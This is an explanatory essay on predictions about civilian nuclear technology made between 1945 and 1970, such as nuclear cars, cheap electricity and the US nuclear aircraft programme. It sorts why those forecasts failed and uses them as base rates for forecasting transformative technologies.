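# Postwar forecasts of civilian nuclear technology as base rates for transformative technology

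## What was predicted for nuclear technology after 1945, and how can the failures be sorted?

Between 1945 and 1970, officials, engineers and journalists predicted that civilian nuclear technology would power cars and aircraft, blast canals with nuclear explosives, and make electricity almost free. Some of these projects got no further than a scale model, while others reached expensive tests. Nuclear power stations became a large industry, though a much smaller one than the forecasts promised. Many of the predictions carried dates and came from people who knew the physics, so forecasters of other transformative technologies, including artificial intelligence, can use the record to check how often such forecasts came true and what stopped the rest.

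### Fission and the reactor

Fission splits the nucleus, the dense core of an atom, where the forces are far stronger than those on the outer electrons that a fire rearranges. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium broke into much lighter elements when they bombarded it with neutrons, the uncharged particles of the nucleus. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result and named it fission early in 1939. Time's *Atomic Power in Ten Years?* (1940) reported to general readers that each split atom releases about 200 million electron-volts (an electron-volt is a unit of energy suited to single atoms).

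A carbon atom gives off about 4 electron-volts when it burns, and one fission releases some 50 million times as much. Because a uranium atom weighs about twenty times as much as a carbon atom, fission releases between two and three million times as much energy per kilogram. A kilogram of uranium that fissions completely yields about 23 million kilowatt-hours of heat, compared with 8.5 for a kilogram of coal.

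The newspaper article *Infant atomic age at crossroads* (1946) repeated the coal figure from the Smyth report, the US government's official account of the bomb project. It also gave a far larger number, 25 billion kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which applies to matter that turns entirely into energy. Fission converts only about a thousandth of the mass, so a reader who applied that number to reactors would have overestimated the energy per kilogram by a factor of roughly a thousand.

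The energy available from natural uranium is lower still because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that slow neutrons split readily. If the rest goes unused, a kilogram of natural uranium still yields as much energy as about 19,000 kilograms of coal. Isotopes of an element have the same chemistry and differ only in weight, so separating them is laborious. One wartime plant bent streams of uranium atoms in a magnetic field and caught the light and heavy ones in different boxes, a method that The New Republic described in 1947 as expensive from the start. The alternative is a breeder reactor, which converts the common isotope, uranium-238, into plutonium, which is also a fuel.

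Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction going at a steady rate. In the common designs, a moderator such as water or graphite slows the neutrons, control rods absorb surplus neutrons, and a coolant carries away the heat to raise steam for a turbine. The reactor replaces the furnace in a coal-fired station, while the turbine, generator and wires stay much the same. It also needs shielding to absorb neutrons and gamma rays before they reach people. The million-fold advantage applies only to the fuel, so using very little uranium does not reduce the cost of the machinery, shielding or staff.

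### From Hiroshima to 1970

Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act a year later. The law gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a monopoly on reactors. The AEC took over the wartime plants in January 1947, and until 1975 it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear technology. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck 1986), an official history for the Department of Energy, recounts that until 1952 the country put virtually all its atomic resources into weapons because uranium was scarce. Even so, an experimental reactor in Idaho made a little electricity in December 1951, and the Navy's prototype submarine reactor started up in March 1953.

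In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful use. He wanted to break a deadlock over disarmament, and his officials also had American exports in mind; one spoke of an "Atomic Marshall Plan". In August 1954 Congress allowed private firms to own reactors. But according to Holl and colleagues, none of the AEC's reactor projects at the time seemed likely to produce significant civilian power within the decade.

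The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, reached its full output of 60 megawatts in December 1957 and made electricity at about ten times the cost of a coal-fired station. Politicians mostly wanted faster development. In the 1956 election campaign, the Democrats accused Eisenhower of falling behind the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and a bill that would have made the AEC build six large plants failed in the House by twelve votes.

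The commercial breakthrough seemed to come in December 1963, when the Jersey Central Power and Light Company ordered a 515-megawatt plant for Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a firm price and without a subsidy. Within four years utilities had ordered 75 plants with a total capacity of more than 45,000 megawatts (45 gigawatts, or GW). By 1967 they were ordering units of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, though the largest plant that had operated for a few years produced 255. Holl and colleagues observe that most of these designs were based on extrapolation rather than operating experience. Before the end of the decade, the early cost estimates looked too low.

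### Who predicted what

Visions of civilian nuclear technology predate the bomb. Ptak (2015) traces an October 1945 *Popular Mechanics* article on the peaceful atom to "The Miracle of U-235", which the physicist R. M. Langer had published in the same magazine in January 1941. The physicist Clark Goodman described how reports filled the radio after President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, and he thought the saying that a little knowledge is dangerous was especially true of atomic energy.

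The best-known claim comes from David Dietz, the Pulitzer Prize-winning science editor of the Scripps-Howard newspapers. In *Atomic energy in the coming era*, Dietz (1945) predicted that motorists would drive for a year on a pellet the size of a vitamin pill instead of filling the tank two or three times a week. Gernsback (1945), in *Atomic Energy and Radio*, predicted broadcasting stations that would fit in briefcases. In the British trade press, the pseudonymous Northern Engineer (1945), in *Our Future Source of Power*, expected an imminent revolution in industry and all forms of transport.

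Paul Boyer's *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), a study of American reactions to the bomb up to 1950, discusses these fantasies under the heading "Anodyne to Terror". Kirkus Reviews noted of the book that the same five years produced forecasts of atomic cars and forebodings of human extinction. The heading is apt, because a public that feared extinction had reason to want the hopeful forecasts.

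Other forecasters in 1945 were more cautious than Dietz. One week after Hiroshima, Aviation Week (1945) reported that the heads of the aircraft industry thought atomic aircraft were far off and expected vast difficulty in harnessing the energy to machinery. Days later, Science News published *Cars Will Run on Gas, Not Atomic Power* (1945). That August, a New Zealand newspaper summarized a *New York Herald Tribune* editorial under the headline *No Atomic Power For Propulsion For Century*. In January 1949, another New Zealand report, *ATOM POWER FOR CARS*, quoted a professor in Wellington who guessed that industrial use was five to ten years away, and only in major power installations, not in cars or aeroplanes.

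In *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, the statistician Andrew Gelman published Mark Palko's list of aims that proved harder than people around 1970 had expected. Palko accepts that sensational popular science is a poor guide to what people really expected, and he relies mostly on statements by researchers and on major public programmes. He also suggests a reason for the sincere optimism of the time. About a decade separated the atomic bomb from a reactor compact enough for a submarine, and people who had lived through that decade naturally expected the next steps to go as fast.

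Officials' personal predictions deserve more weight than a magazine vision because the officials had access to the technical work, but nobody had estimated what the predicted technologies would cost. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the AEC, spoke in 1954 of electricity too cheap to meter. Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who chaired the agency from 1961, wrote of nuclear shuttles to the moon and plutonium-heated swimming pools for divers. Promoting nuclear energy was part of the job, and *Our Atomic World*, an AEC booklet by Craven from the early 1960s, opens with its "myriad benefits".

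Engineering programme targets were much more sober. They came with budgets and reactor designs, and the people who set them had to defend them before Congress. In 1958 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the AEC, thought economic nuclear power was possible by 1970 if the agency gave the work firm direction. The AEC's own plan of February 1960 aimed for competitive plants by 1968, and only in regions where fuel was expensive. Steven Del Sesto's *Science, Politics, and Controversy* (1979), a history of civilian nuclear power from 1946 to 1974, is the counterpart to Boyer for these targets, and Holl and colleagues draw on it repeatedly.

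Another kind of forecast, the official statistical projection, multiplies an estimate of total demand by an estimate of the nuclear share, so an error in either affects the result. In its 1962 report to President Kennedy, the AEC assumed that American energy consumption would double by 1990 and estimated that nuclear plants could supply up to two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000. The AEC itself called this estimate optimistic. Kennedy did not endorse the report, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy objected that it had not considered nuclear energy in relation to total American energy supply and demand.

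*The Utopian Promise of the Peacetime Atom* (Woodbury, 1955), written for the mass-circulation magazine *Look*, is more useful than the other popular articles because Woodbury gave dates for atomic ships, aircraft and small power stations. He was right that uranium holds at least a million times the energy of oil, pound for pound. He also said plainly that atomic power could not yet compete with coal and oil, and he had given up on atomic cars. The Harvard Crimson's *Up and Atom*, a review of his book of the same year, had already noted his pessimism about such cars.

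| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz | 1945 | A car runs for a year on one small pellet | None | Journalist's vision |
| Gernsback | 1945 | Broadcasting stations fit in briefcases | None | Journalist's vision |
| Aircraft industry heads, in Aviation Week | 1945 | Atomic aircraft are far off | None | Industry opinion |
| *New York Herald Tribune*, in *No Atomic Power For Propulsion For Century* | 1945 | No atomic propulsion | 2045 | Editorial |
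| Professor in Wellington, in *ATOM POWER FOR CARS* | 1949 | Industrial use in large power installations only | 1954–59 | Expert's guess |
| Lewis Strauss, AEC chairman | 1954 | Electricity too cheap to meter | Within his listeners' children's lives | Official's remark |
| Woodbury | 1955 | Small atomic stations in remote regions | 1960 | Journalist's vision |
| Woodbury | 1955 | Atomic passenger ships | 1965–75 | Journalist's vision |
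| Woodbury | 1955 | Atomic aircraft | About 1980 | Journalist's vision |
| Woodbury | 1955 | Hydrogen explosives dig a canal on the scale of Panama | None | Journalist's vision |
| Ford Motor Company | 1957 | A car with a reactor in the rear, if reactors and shields shrink | None | Styling concept |
| Joint Committee, in Holl and colleagues | 1958 | Economic nuclear power in the United States | 1970 | Programme target |
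| AEC, in Holl and colleagues | 1960 | Plants compete where fuel is dear | 1968 | Programme target |
| AEC, in Holl and colleagues | 1962 | Up to two-thirds of US electricity | 2000 | Statistical projection |
| Jersey Central, in Holl and colleagues | 1963 | Oyster Creek beats a conventional plant on cost | About 1974 | Company projection |
| AEC | 1973 | 1,000 reactors in the United States | 2000 | Statistical projection |

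### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a builder promises to fit a kitchen in six weeks, and five of the last twenty kitchens this builder fitted were ready on the promised day. A cautious customer would start from a one-in-four chance that the new kitchen will be on time, then adjust for whatever is special about it. That one in four is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases that turned out a given way, used as the starting point for a forecast. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate is calculated. A different reference class, such as all the kitchens in the city or all the work this builder ever did, would give a different base rate.

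Nuclear forecasts present the same choice on a larger scale. The base rate will be near zero if the class consists of Dietz, Gernsback and their imitators, and higher if it includes the Wellington professor and the AEC's reactor targets. Wang's *Technological predictions* shows how much the choice can change the result. After reading a collection of *Popular Mechanics* forecasts from 1903 to 1970, he judged that most of those made before 1950 came true, while most of the later ones failed, except in communications. The collection is a picture book and Wang says that it lacks rigour, so his tally is useful as an illustration but not as a measurement.

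He also notes that many of the failed predictions depended on very cheap energy, which people in the 1950s expected nuclear power to provide. If twenty forecasts rest on one false assumption, their joint failure is closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

### Four kinds of failure and three tests

A base rate shows how often forecasts failed but not why, and the reason for an old failure determines whether it is relevant to a new technology. Most failed nuclear forecasts fit into four categories. A forecast is a physical failure if natural law or material limits rule out the device at the promised size, weight or performance. In an economic failure, the device works but costs more than it is worth, or a rival does the job better. Euratom, the joint nuclear programme of six European countries, faced this problem by 1960, when rising coal output and cheap Middle Eastern oil removed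 much of the case for reactors and planners cut their estimates. In a regulatory failure, law, treaty or licensing forbids the device or makes it too slow or costly to build. In an acceptance failure, the people affected refuse the device, regardless of its cost or legality.

Most projects had more than one of these problems, so it is useful to identify the binding obstacle, the one whose removal alone would have let the forecast come true. Three tests help to find it.

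A failure can be classed as physical if an engineer in the year of the forecast could have calculated that the device would be too heavy, as with the shield of a nuclear car. Such a failure is weak evidence about expert judgement, because the people who had done the calculation were not the ones making the forecast. This test is less reliable where the limit lies in materials, because materials improve. Ford, for example, admitted that its atomic car depended on lighter reactors and shields that did not yet exist.

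Comparison with countries that had different rules also helps to sort the failures. American law and public acceptance are the main possible explanations when a device failed in the United States but succeeded abroad, and probably not the cause when it failed in both places. Kenneth Nichols, a consultant to two New England nuclear stations, wrote that an American plant took almost twice as long to build as one of American design in France, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea, and he blamed opponents who exploited hearings and changing regulations. His comparison is the right kind of evidence, but he was hardly neutral, and countries also differ in fuel prices and in how they organise construction.

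The last test is whether removing the stated obstacle would have been enough. Usually this can only be answered with a thought experiment, but in one case Congress did remove the obstacle. Until 1954 the law barred private firms from owning reactors, and a 1952 Joint Committee report had concluded that nuclear power could not develop under that law. After Congress changed it, the AEC invited proposals from industry and received four, two of which asked for government projects with some industrial participation. Manufacturers then asked for protection against the cost of accidents, and in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act provided 500 million dollars of federal cover above what private insurers offered. Even so, nine years passed between the 1954 change and the order for Oyster Creek. The legal bar was real, but the binding obstacle was that nuclear electricity still cost too much.

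### Why the announced reason may mislead

The reason an agency or company gives for cancelling a project is evidence, and often the only evidence available, but it needs checking, especially when the reason is cost. Nearly every other obstacle eventually raises costs: a heavier shield needs a bigger vehicle, a slow licence adds interest on the loan, and a lawsuit adds delay and fees. "Too expensive" can therefore describe any of the four kinds of failure. In its 1967 review of civilian power, the AEC conceded that "inadequate depth in reactor design and engineering efforts" had led to delays, higher costs and some cancellations. An accountant would have classed those projects as economic failures, although their problems began in design and engineering.

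The people who announce a cancellation also have an interest in how it is explained. An official would rather blame the budget than admit that the device could never have worked. A manufacturer may prefer to blame the regulator, and campaigners like to claim a victory. The first obstacle to occur also ends the project, so nobody finds out whether later ones would have ended it too.

A judgment about a machine may also apply to only one of its uses. The Shippingport reactor was first designed to power an aircraft carrier, a project the Eisenhower administration dropped as too expensive. Engineers removed the naval features and used the reactor to generate electricity, though at a cost that only a government wanting to demonstrate the technology would have paid.

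Some failures cannot be assigned to a single obstacle. In the early 1970s the AEC gave up its plan to bury highly radioactive waste in Kansas salt mines. Holl and colleagues list technical problems with the salt, opposition from local citizens and officials, and a determined congressman, Joe Skubitz. Solving the technical problems would still have left the political opposition, and vice versa. The plan should therefore be recorded as having several obstacles, with no single binding one.

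## Why did nuclear cars and aircraft never work?

Shielding alone was enough to rule out the atomic car, whereas the Kansas waste plan had several obstacles. A reactor small enough to drive a car still needs a shield several times as heavy as the car. An aircraft can carry far more weight, so for aircraft the calculation was close, and the United States spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars working out whether one could carry a reactor and its shield.

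### Why a small reactor needs a large shield

Gamma rays weaken by the same proportion in every layer of a shield. If five centimetres of lead let through a tenth of them, ten centimetres let through a hundredth. In symbols, a thickness x reduces the radiation by a factor R when

x = ln(R) / μ

where ln is the natural logarithm and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs the rays. For gamma rays of 3 million electron-volts, among the most penetrating that fission produces in quantity, μ in lead is about 0.48 per centimetre. Each 4.8 centimetres of lead therefore cuts the dose tenfold.

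The reactor's power enters this formula only through R. A reactor with ten times the power gives off ten times the radiation, which one more 4.8-centimetre layer of shielding offsets. Small reactors are therefore at a disadvantage, because cutting the power to a tenth saves only one such layer.

Take a car with 100 kilowatts (134 horsepower) at the wheels and a driver two metres from the reactor.

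| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from the reactor | 400 kW | A quarter of the heat reaches the wheels |
| Fissions per second | 1.25 × 10¹⁶ | 200 million electron-volts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, per fission |
| Gamma rays given off at once | 14 kW | About 7 of the 200 million electron-volts |
| Dose to an unshielded driver | 0.75 gray per second | The rays spread over a sphere of 50 square metres; tissue absorbs 0.0027 of the energy per kilogram and square metre |
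| Permissible dose | 2 microsieverts per hour | One millisievert a year, over 500 hours of driving |
| Reduction needed | About 1.3 billion | For gamma rays, one gray equals one sievert |
| Thickness of lead | 44 cm | ln(1.3 billion) / 0.48 |
| Weight of lead | 12 tonnes | A shell around a core 40 cm across |

A gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of body, and a dose of four or five grays kills about half the people who receive it without treatment. The unshielded driver would receive that dose in about six seconds.

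Changing the assumptions does little to lighten the shield. If the driver accepts fifty times the dose, the American annual limit for radiation workers, the lead becomes 8 centimetres thinner but still weighs eight tonnes. A 10-kilowatt engine, about right for a motor scooter, needs more than nine tonnes of lead at the original dose. Even a core shrunk to a point would need four tonnes. The estimate somewhat exaggerates the lead needed because it treats every gamma ray as a penetrating one. But it also leaves out rays from fission products in the fuel, rays produced inside the shield and rays that scatter through it, all of which add to the weight required.

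A better shielding material could not have made the car practical either. At these energies all materials absorb gamma rays roughly in proportion to their mass, and protecting the driver takes about five tonnes of shielding per square metre. A dense metal saves weight only because the shell around the core is smaller. A tungsten shield giving the same protection would weigh between seven and eight tonnes.

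The car would also need shielding against neutrons, which pass through lead rather easily. Light elements, especially hydrogen, slow neutrons best, and roughly 22 centimetres of water reduces the number of fast neutrons tenfold. At least another metre of water or plastic would have to surround the lead, making the shielded reactor more than three metres wide.

A 100-megawatt aircraft reactor is 250 times as powerful as a 400-kilowatt reactor, but it needs only about 12 centimetres more lead to keep the dose the same at the same distance. Shield weight per kilowatt therefore falls steeply as reactors get larger. This suits power stations, as well as ships, which can carry the weight.

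### The Ford Nucleon

Ford's 1957 atomic car, the Nucleon, never got beyond a three-eighths-scale model. The designers put the passengers far forward and hung a power capsule between two booms at the back. Drivers were to exchange the capsule at a service station after 5,000 miles or more.

A car averaging 20 kilowatts at the wheels would use about a third of a gram of uranium-235 to drive 5,000 miles. Dietz's 1945 forecast of a year's fuel supply the size of a vitamin pill was therefore about right as a quantity of energy. But the pill could not have worked as a reactor, because a chain reaction in uranium-235 needs at least three-quarters of a kilogram even in the most favourable arrangement with water, and a practical reactor needs more.

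The nuclear car is among the clearest physical failures, since calculation alone could show that its shield would be too heavy. Ford had assumed that shields would become much lighter. The lead alone would have weighed about eight times as much as a family Ford of the period, which weighed around a tonne and a half. Placing the reactor capsule a metre or two further from the driver would reduce the driver's dose by a factor of roughly two to four, but less than 3 centimetres of lead would have the same effect, and the extra distance would not protect a pedestrian standing behind the car. The car would also need much of its shield in the garage, because fission products keep emitting gamma rays after the reactor stops.

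### What an atomic aircraft would weigh

Nuclear power was attractive for bombers because it promised greater range. Jets of the late 1940s could fly far or fast, but their fuel consumption made it hard to do both. Gasser (2023), in *A Brief Case History of the Air Force Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, recalls that the Air Force had tried hydrogen and powdered metals as fuels before it became interested in reactors. Gasser was the Air Force's engineering officer on the early project and continued to believe in it.

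In the summer of 1948 the AEC had the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assemble a group of scientists, the Lexington Project, to judge whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was possible. *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft* (Ellis, 1950), a status report from the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, summarizes their technical assumptions. They assumed a reactor core 1.2 metres across, inside a shield about 1.2 metres thick and six times as dense as water. The shield would weigh 145 tonnes. The whole aircraft would weigh about 240 tonnes if liquid bismuth cooled the reactor and 410 tonnes if air did. The heavier version would weigh about as much as a fully loaded Boeing 747. The group thought that some form of nuclear flight could well be achieved but did not expect it to be supersonic.

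Fifteen months later, Ellis was more hopeful. New theoretical work by the physicist Hans Bethe and others suggested that 100 tonnes of shield might be enough for the same core. A smaller core would save more weight, because every layer of the shield would cover a smaller sphere. But a small core has less surface from which the coolant can draw heat, so the fuel has to run hotter to deliver the same power. Ellis illustrated this trade-off with rough calculations for an aircraft flying slightly faster than sound.

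| Core diameter | Weight of aircraft | Hottest fuel surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 tonnes | Not applicable |
| 15 cm | 75 tonnes | 3,720 °C |
| 46 cm | 104 tonnes | 930 °C |
| 61 cm | 121 tonnes | 780 °C |
| 91 cm | 160 tonnes | 675 °C |

The first row again assumes a point-sized reactor. Even with no core, the aircraft weighs 62 tonnes, half of it shield. In the second row, the fuel is hotter than the melting point of tungsten. Ellis thought the weights were probably somewhat optimistic, because they assumed an aircraft only twice as heavy as its shield.

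The calculations also allowed each crew member a generous dose of 25 roentgens (about a quarter of a gray) per mission. Ellis pointed out that this would limit a person to at most eight flights in a lifetime, assuming no accidents. He proposed about 5 roentgens per day of flying, which would have required a heavier shield. A nuclear bomber also had to land with its whole shield, whereas an ordinary bomber is lighter on landing because it has burned its fuel. In one design, the landing requirement doubled the reactor's power from 111 to 222 megawatts.

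Dividing the shield was the one effective way designers had to save weight. They wrapped the reactor mainly in light material against neutrons, put the crew up to 30 metres away at the other end of the aircraft, and surrounded the small cabin with heavy material against gamma rays. The distance also reduced the crew's exposure to radiation. One design in Ellis's report has 53 tonnes of shielding around the reactor and 20 around the crew. The Lexington group had gone further and suggested a nuclear tug that would tow another aircraft on a cable about a kilometre long.

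The divided shield saved weight but protected only the crew. Tyres, oils, insulation and electronics now had to withstand radiation, and ground staff could not simply walk up to the aircraft after it landed. The lighter shield therefore required a research programme on materials and remote handling.

### Two ways to heat the air

A jet engine compresses air, heats it and lets it expand through a turbine and out of a nozzle. In a nuclear jet, the heat comes from a reactor instead of burning fuel. A 1957 talk, now on NASA's website, ranked the shield's weight as the first major disadvantage to overcome. It described the direct cycle, in which air from the compressor passes through the reactor itself, as the simplest engine. General Electric developed this version. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the core to a second loop of liquid metal,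 which heats the air in radiators inside the engine.

General Electric's direct cycle used simple machinery that could be tested early, but air carries heat badly, so the design needed a large core and hence a large shield. Pratt & Whitney's liquid-metal design allowed a small core and a lighter aircraft. But in November 1959, after eight years of work, the AEC noted that no reactor had ever used the chosen coolant, that the structural alloy was still under development, and that Pratt & Whitney had never built or operated a reactor. The AEC could not choose between the two designs with any technical confidence.

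### Fifteen years of changing targets

The fullest record of the programme is the *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, published in 1963 by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. An appendix of more than fifty pages describes each change of plan.

The Air Force began with a feasibility study in May 1946, run by the Fairchild Engine and Airplane Corporation. The study lasted five years, cost about $21 million and concluded that nuclear flight was feasible. In 1951 the Air Force and the AEC hired General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and the aircraft makers Convair and Lockheed. From April 1952 the goal was to fly a converted B-36 bomber, the X-6, on nuclear power by 1956 or 1957.

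That plan lasted about a year. In March 1953 an Air Force advisory committee recommended halving the programme because the state of the art did not justify its size, and in April the National Security Council decided that national security did not require the programme. General Electric had already made most of the major parts of its first reactor. Gasser blames opponents within the Defense Department for the decision and reports that the programme's outside critics were ecstatic.

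By November 1954 the programme was urgent again and had a harder goal. The Air Force wanted a bomber, Weapon System 125-A, that would cruise just below the speed of sound, dash at supersonic speed near its target and be in service in 1963. The government cancelled the bomber in December 1956, after a meeting with President Eisenhower. The head of the joint Air Force and AEC office later explained that the available materials were not good enough, so the predicted aircraft had become too heavy and its supersonic dash too short.

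The nuclear aircraft programme had no flight goal in early 1957, but regained one in April. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, a congressional subcommittee urged Eisenhower to speed up the programme, and the Air Force asked to put a nuclear engine into a modified KC-135 tanker. Eisenhower refused in February 1958. He wanted a useful military aircraft and thought a quick demonstration would divert engineers from the basic problems. In October 1958 the programme took on a new goal, a subsonic aircraft that could stay aloft for days carrying missiles. That goal was dropped in July 1959, and the programme returned to research on better reactors.

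The expected date of the first flight changed with each plan. The first row below comes from the Lexington forecast and the rest come from GAO's history.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First nuclear flight | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1948 | Lexington group | About 1963 | 15 |
| December 1950 | Defense Department research board | 1956–57 (engine ready to install) | 6 |
| April 1952 | Air Force | 1956–57 | 4–5 |
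| September 1955 | General Electric | Second half of 1960 | 5 |
| April 1957 | Air Force | Late 1963 or 1964 | 6–7 |
| July 1959 | Air Force advisory committee | About 1964 | 5 |
| July 1960 | Approved General Electric plan | Mid-1965 | 5 |

In 1960 the nuclear aircraft programme expected its first flight to be at least as far away as it had in 1952. The Lexington group, which was not trying to sell an aircraft, made much better forecasts than the people running the programme.

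How accurate the forecast was depends on what it predicted, and accounts differ. Thornton and Rothstein (1962), in *Comprehensive Technical Report, General Electric Direct-Air-Cycle Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, quote it as "approximately 15 years at a cost well in excess of one billion dollars". Idaho National Laboratory's (2024) history of the Idaho test site likewise gives 15 years and at least 1 billion dollars. *Giving Wings to the Atom*, a chronology of the General Electric project, gives 15 to 20 years and 2 billion dollars, and Gasser recalls a prediction that flight was at least 20 years away. Ellis's summary, written closest to the time of the forecast, includes neither dates nor costs.

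The best supported version of the Lexington estimate is fifteen years and more than a billion dollars, because Thornton and Rothstein quote it directly with a reference to the report, and the Idaho history agrees. Gasser wrote as a participant whose work the report had threatened. On any of these versions, the Lexington group was slightly too optimistic. When President Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961, it had spent a billion dollars, and he estimated that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion.

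### What the programme built and flew

The money did produce working reactors. In November 1954, Oak Ridge ran a small one whose fuel was dissolved in a circulating liquid, at temperatures in the range a turbojet needs. The experiment took nine days and cost about $4 million.

General Electric then built a series of Heat Transfer Reactor Experiments in Idaho. On 31 January 1956 the first of them ran a modified J47 jet engine on nuclear heat alone, and that year it ran at high power for 151 hours against a design goal of 100. The second, which began in July 1957, mainly tested fuel and other parts for later reactors. It ran for 1,299 hours and heated some test pieces to about 1,540 °C. The third had the horizontal layout that an aircraft would need and drove two engines for a total of 126 hours. In its last tests, which ended in January 1961, the engines started on nuclear power without chemical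 fuel.

These experiments showed that a reactor can run a jet engine, but because the engine stood on the ground, they could not show that it would lift its own shield. The thrust available to do so depended heavily on the temperature of the air entering the turbine. General Electric expected its XMA-1A engine, with metal fuel elements and air at about 815 °C, to produce 26,000 pounds of thrust. It expected an improved version with air at 925 °C to produce 42,000 pounds, 60 per cent more, but the fuel needed to reach that temperature was still in development when the programme ended.

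Convair meanwhile fitted a B-36 with a one-megawatt reactor and a shielded crew cabin. This aircraft, the NB-36H, made 47 flights between September 1955 and March 1957. It flew entirely on its ordinary engines, although popular accounts sometimes call it nuclear-powered. The reactor provided radiation so that engineers could measure how well the cabin protected the crew and how much radiation the air scattered back into it. The reactors that Ellis listed for propulsion were at least a hundred times as powerful.

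The nuclear aircraft program cost about $1,040 million through June 1961, including $839 million for operations and $201 million for facilities and equipment. The Air Force paid $518 million, the AEC $508 million and the Navy $14 million. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) puts the total at about $12 billion in today's money. When the program ended, more than 7,000 people worked for the contractors, but nobody had built even a prototype of the aircraft.

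### Four explanations for the failure

GAO's auditors blamed unstable management, arguing that no project this complex could succeed efficiently while its objectives kept changing. There is strong evidence that they did change. The AEC asked the Defense Department in December 1948 whether it wanted a nuclear aircraft and did not get an answer until March 1951. Congress counted seven advisory committees in a decade. The goal of General Electric's contracts alone changed from a flying test bed to component research, then to a supersonic bomber, a missile carrier and research again.

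Yet the auditors could put a figure on only a small amount of waste. Idle facilities cost 17 million dollars and unused designs 3 million, together about 2 per cent of the total. GAO also did not assess whether the changes of objective were justified. Repeatedly missing performance targets would have made the programme unstable under any management, and several of the changes clearly followed from technical problems. The 1953 committee had judged the technology unready, and Weapon System 125-A ended when the materials proved inadequate.

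A better criticism is that the programme pursued early flight before it had developed a good enough reactor. According to Gasser, Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who later led the nuclear submarine project, told the Fairchild engineers in the 1940s to stop designing whole aircraft and concentrate on reactor materials, fuel elements and shielding. Gasser concedes that Rickover was right on several points. In July 1959, after about 900 million dollars had been spent, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, Herbert York, made much the same complaint. His office wrote that most of the money had gone into shortcuts to early flight: materials that could fly soonest, turbine machinery, buildings, and radiation tests on tyres. Only a small fraction had gone into a high-performance reactor. The resulting engine could "just barely fly" and was still at least four years from flight.

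General Electric had a different explanation. Thornton and Rothstein write that the programme ended primarily because the military had no specific requirement for a slow, long-endurance aircraft. There is some support for this: in June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw considerable military potential in nuclear aircraft but could not name a requirement or a weapon system for them. But General Electric was the largest contractor and had reason to prefer an explanation that did not blame its engine. The military had also issued requirements in 1951, 1955 and 1958, then withdrew or replaced them as the expected aircraft fell short or other weapons looked better. Kennedy combined the technical and military considerations when he told Congress that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote".

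Weight and temperature almost completely explain why the supersonic bomber was never built. In 1957 two Air Force boards found that nobody could meet the 1955 requirement with existing technology, and a Defense Department panel agreed the next year. The physical case against a subsonic aircraft is weaker. A Defense Department group that reviewed both engines around January 1960 saw no fundamental limit on either, and an Air Force committee thought the direct cycle could fly by about 1964, with marginal performance. Smithsonian Magazine reports that many physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, had thought the idea close to lunacy with the technology of the day. Judging by the ground tests, a large, slow nuclear aircraft probably could have flown in the late 1960s.

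The nuclear bomber could no longer justify its cost. According to the Idaho history, the Lexington group had warned in 1948 that guided missiles might make an atomic bomber obsolete within fifteen years, and this part of their forecast came true. The first American intercontinental missiles entered service in 1959, and missile submarines went on patrol in 1960. Ordinary bombers had improved too. In January 1957 three B-52s flew around the world without landing, refuelling from tankers on the way, so unlimited range no longer required a reactor. At public hearings in July 1959 the Deputy Secretary of Defense cited a Pentagon study that found no substantial improvement over chemically fuelled aircraft.

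When obstacles are removed one at a time, the two aircraft appear to have failed for different reasons. Even with steady management and a firm requirement, the supersonic bomber of 1963 would have been impossible because the fuel could not run hot enough in a small enough core. This was a physical failure, but unlike the car's, it was due to the materials of the time. Without missiles and tankers, the Air Force would have had good reason to pay the second billion for a subsonic aircraft, so that failure is best counted as economic. Later history fits this reading. Reactor materials have improved a great deal since 1961 and Woodbury's date of about 1980 for atomic aircraft has long passed, but no air force has found it worthwhile to revive the crewed design.

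Public safety concerns might have stopped the aircraft anyway. In December 1957 a government committee advised against flying over the continental United States with any reactor that could release a significant amount of fission products in a crash, and recommended a coastal or island base. A year later the AEC decided against test flights from its Idaho site, where the Air Force had already paid for runway designs. The programme ended before it needed a base, so nobody learned whether any community would have accepted one.

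### The Soviet aircraft and the engine without a crew

The Soviet program helps test explanations that depend on American committees. Early in 1958, General Electric studied a nuclear turbojet described in a Soviet book and judged the data realistic, but found no sign that anyone was building the engine. That December, Aviation Week wrongly reported that a Soviet nuclear bomber was already flying. From 1961, the Soviet Union made several dozen research flights with the Tu-95LAL, a converted bomber with a small reactor in its fuselage. Like the NB-36H, it flew on ordinary engines and tested shielding. Its planned successor, with nuclear turboprops, never flew.

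The Soviet Union stopped at almost the same stage as the United States, despite having a different government, different contractors and no congressional subcommittee. This is evidence against American mismanagement as the deciding obstacle. It does not show whether weight or competition from missiles was decisive, because the Soviet Union faced the same physics and was building the same kind of missiles.

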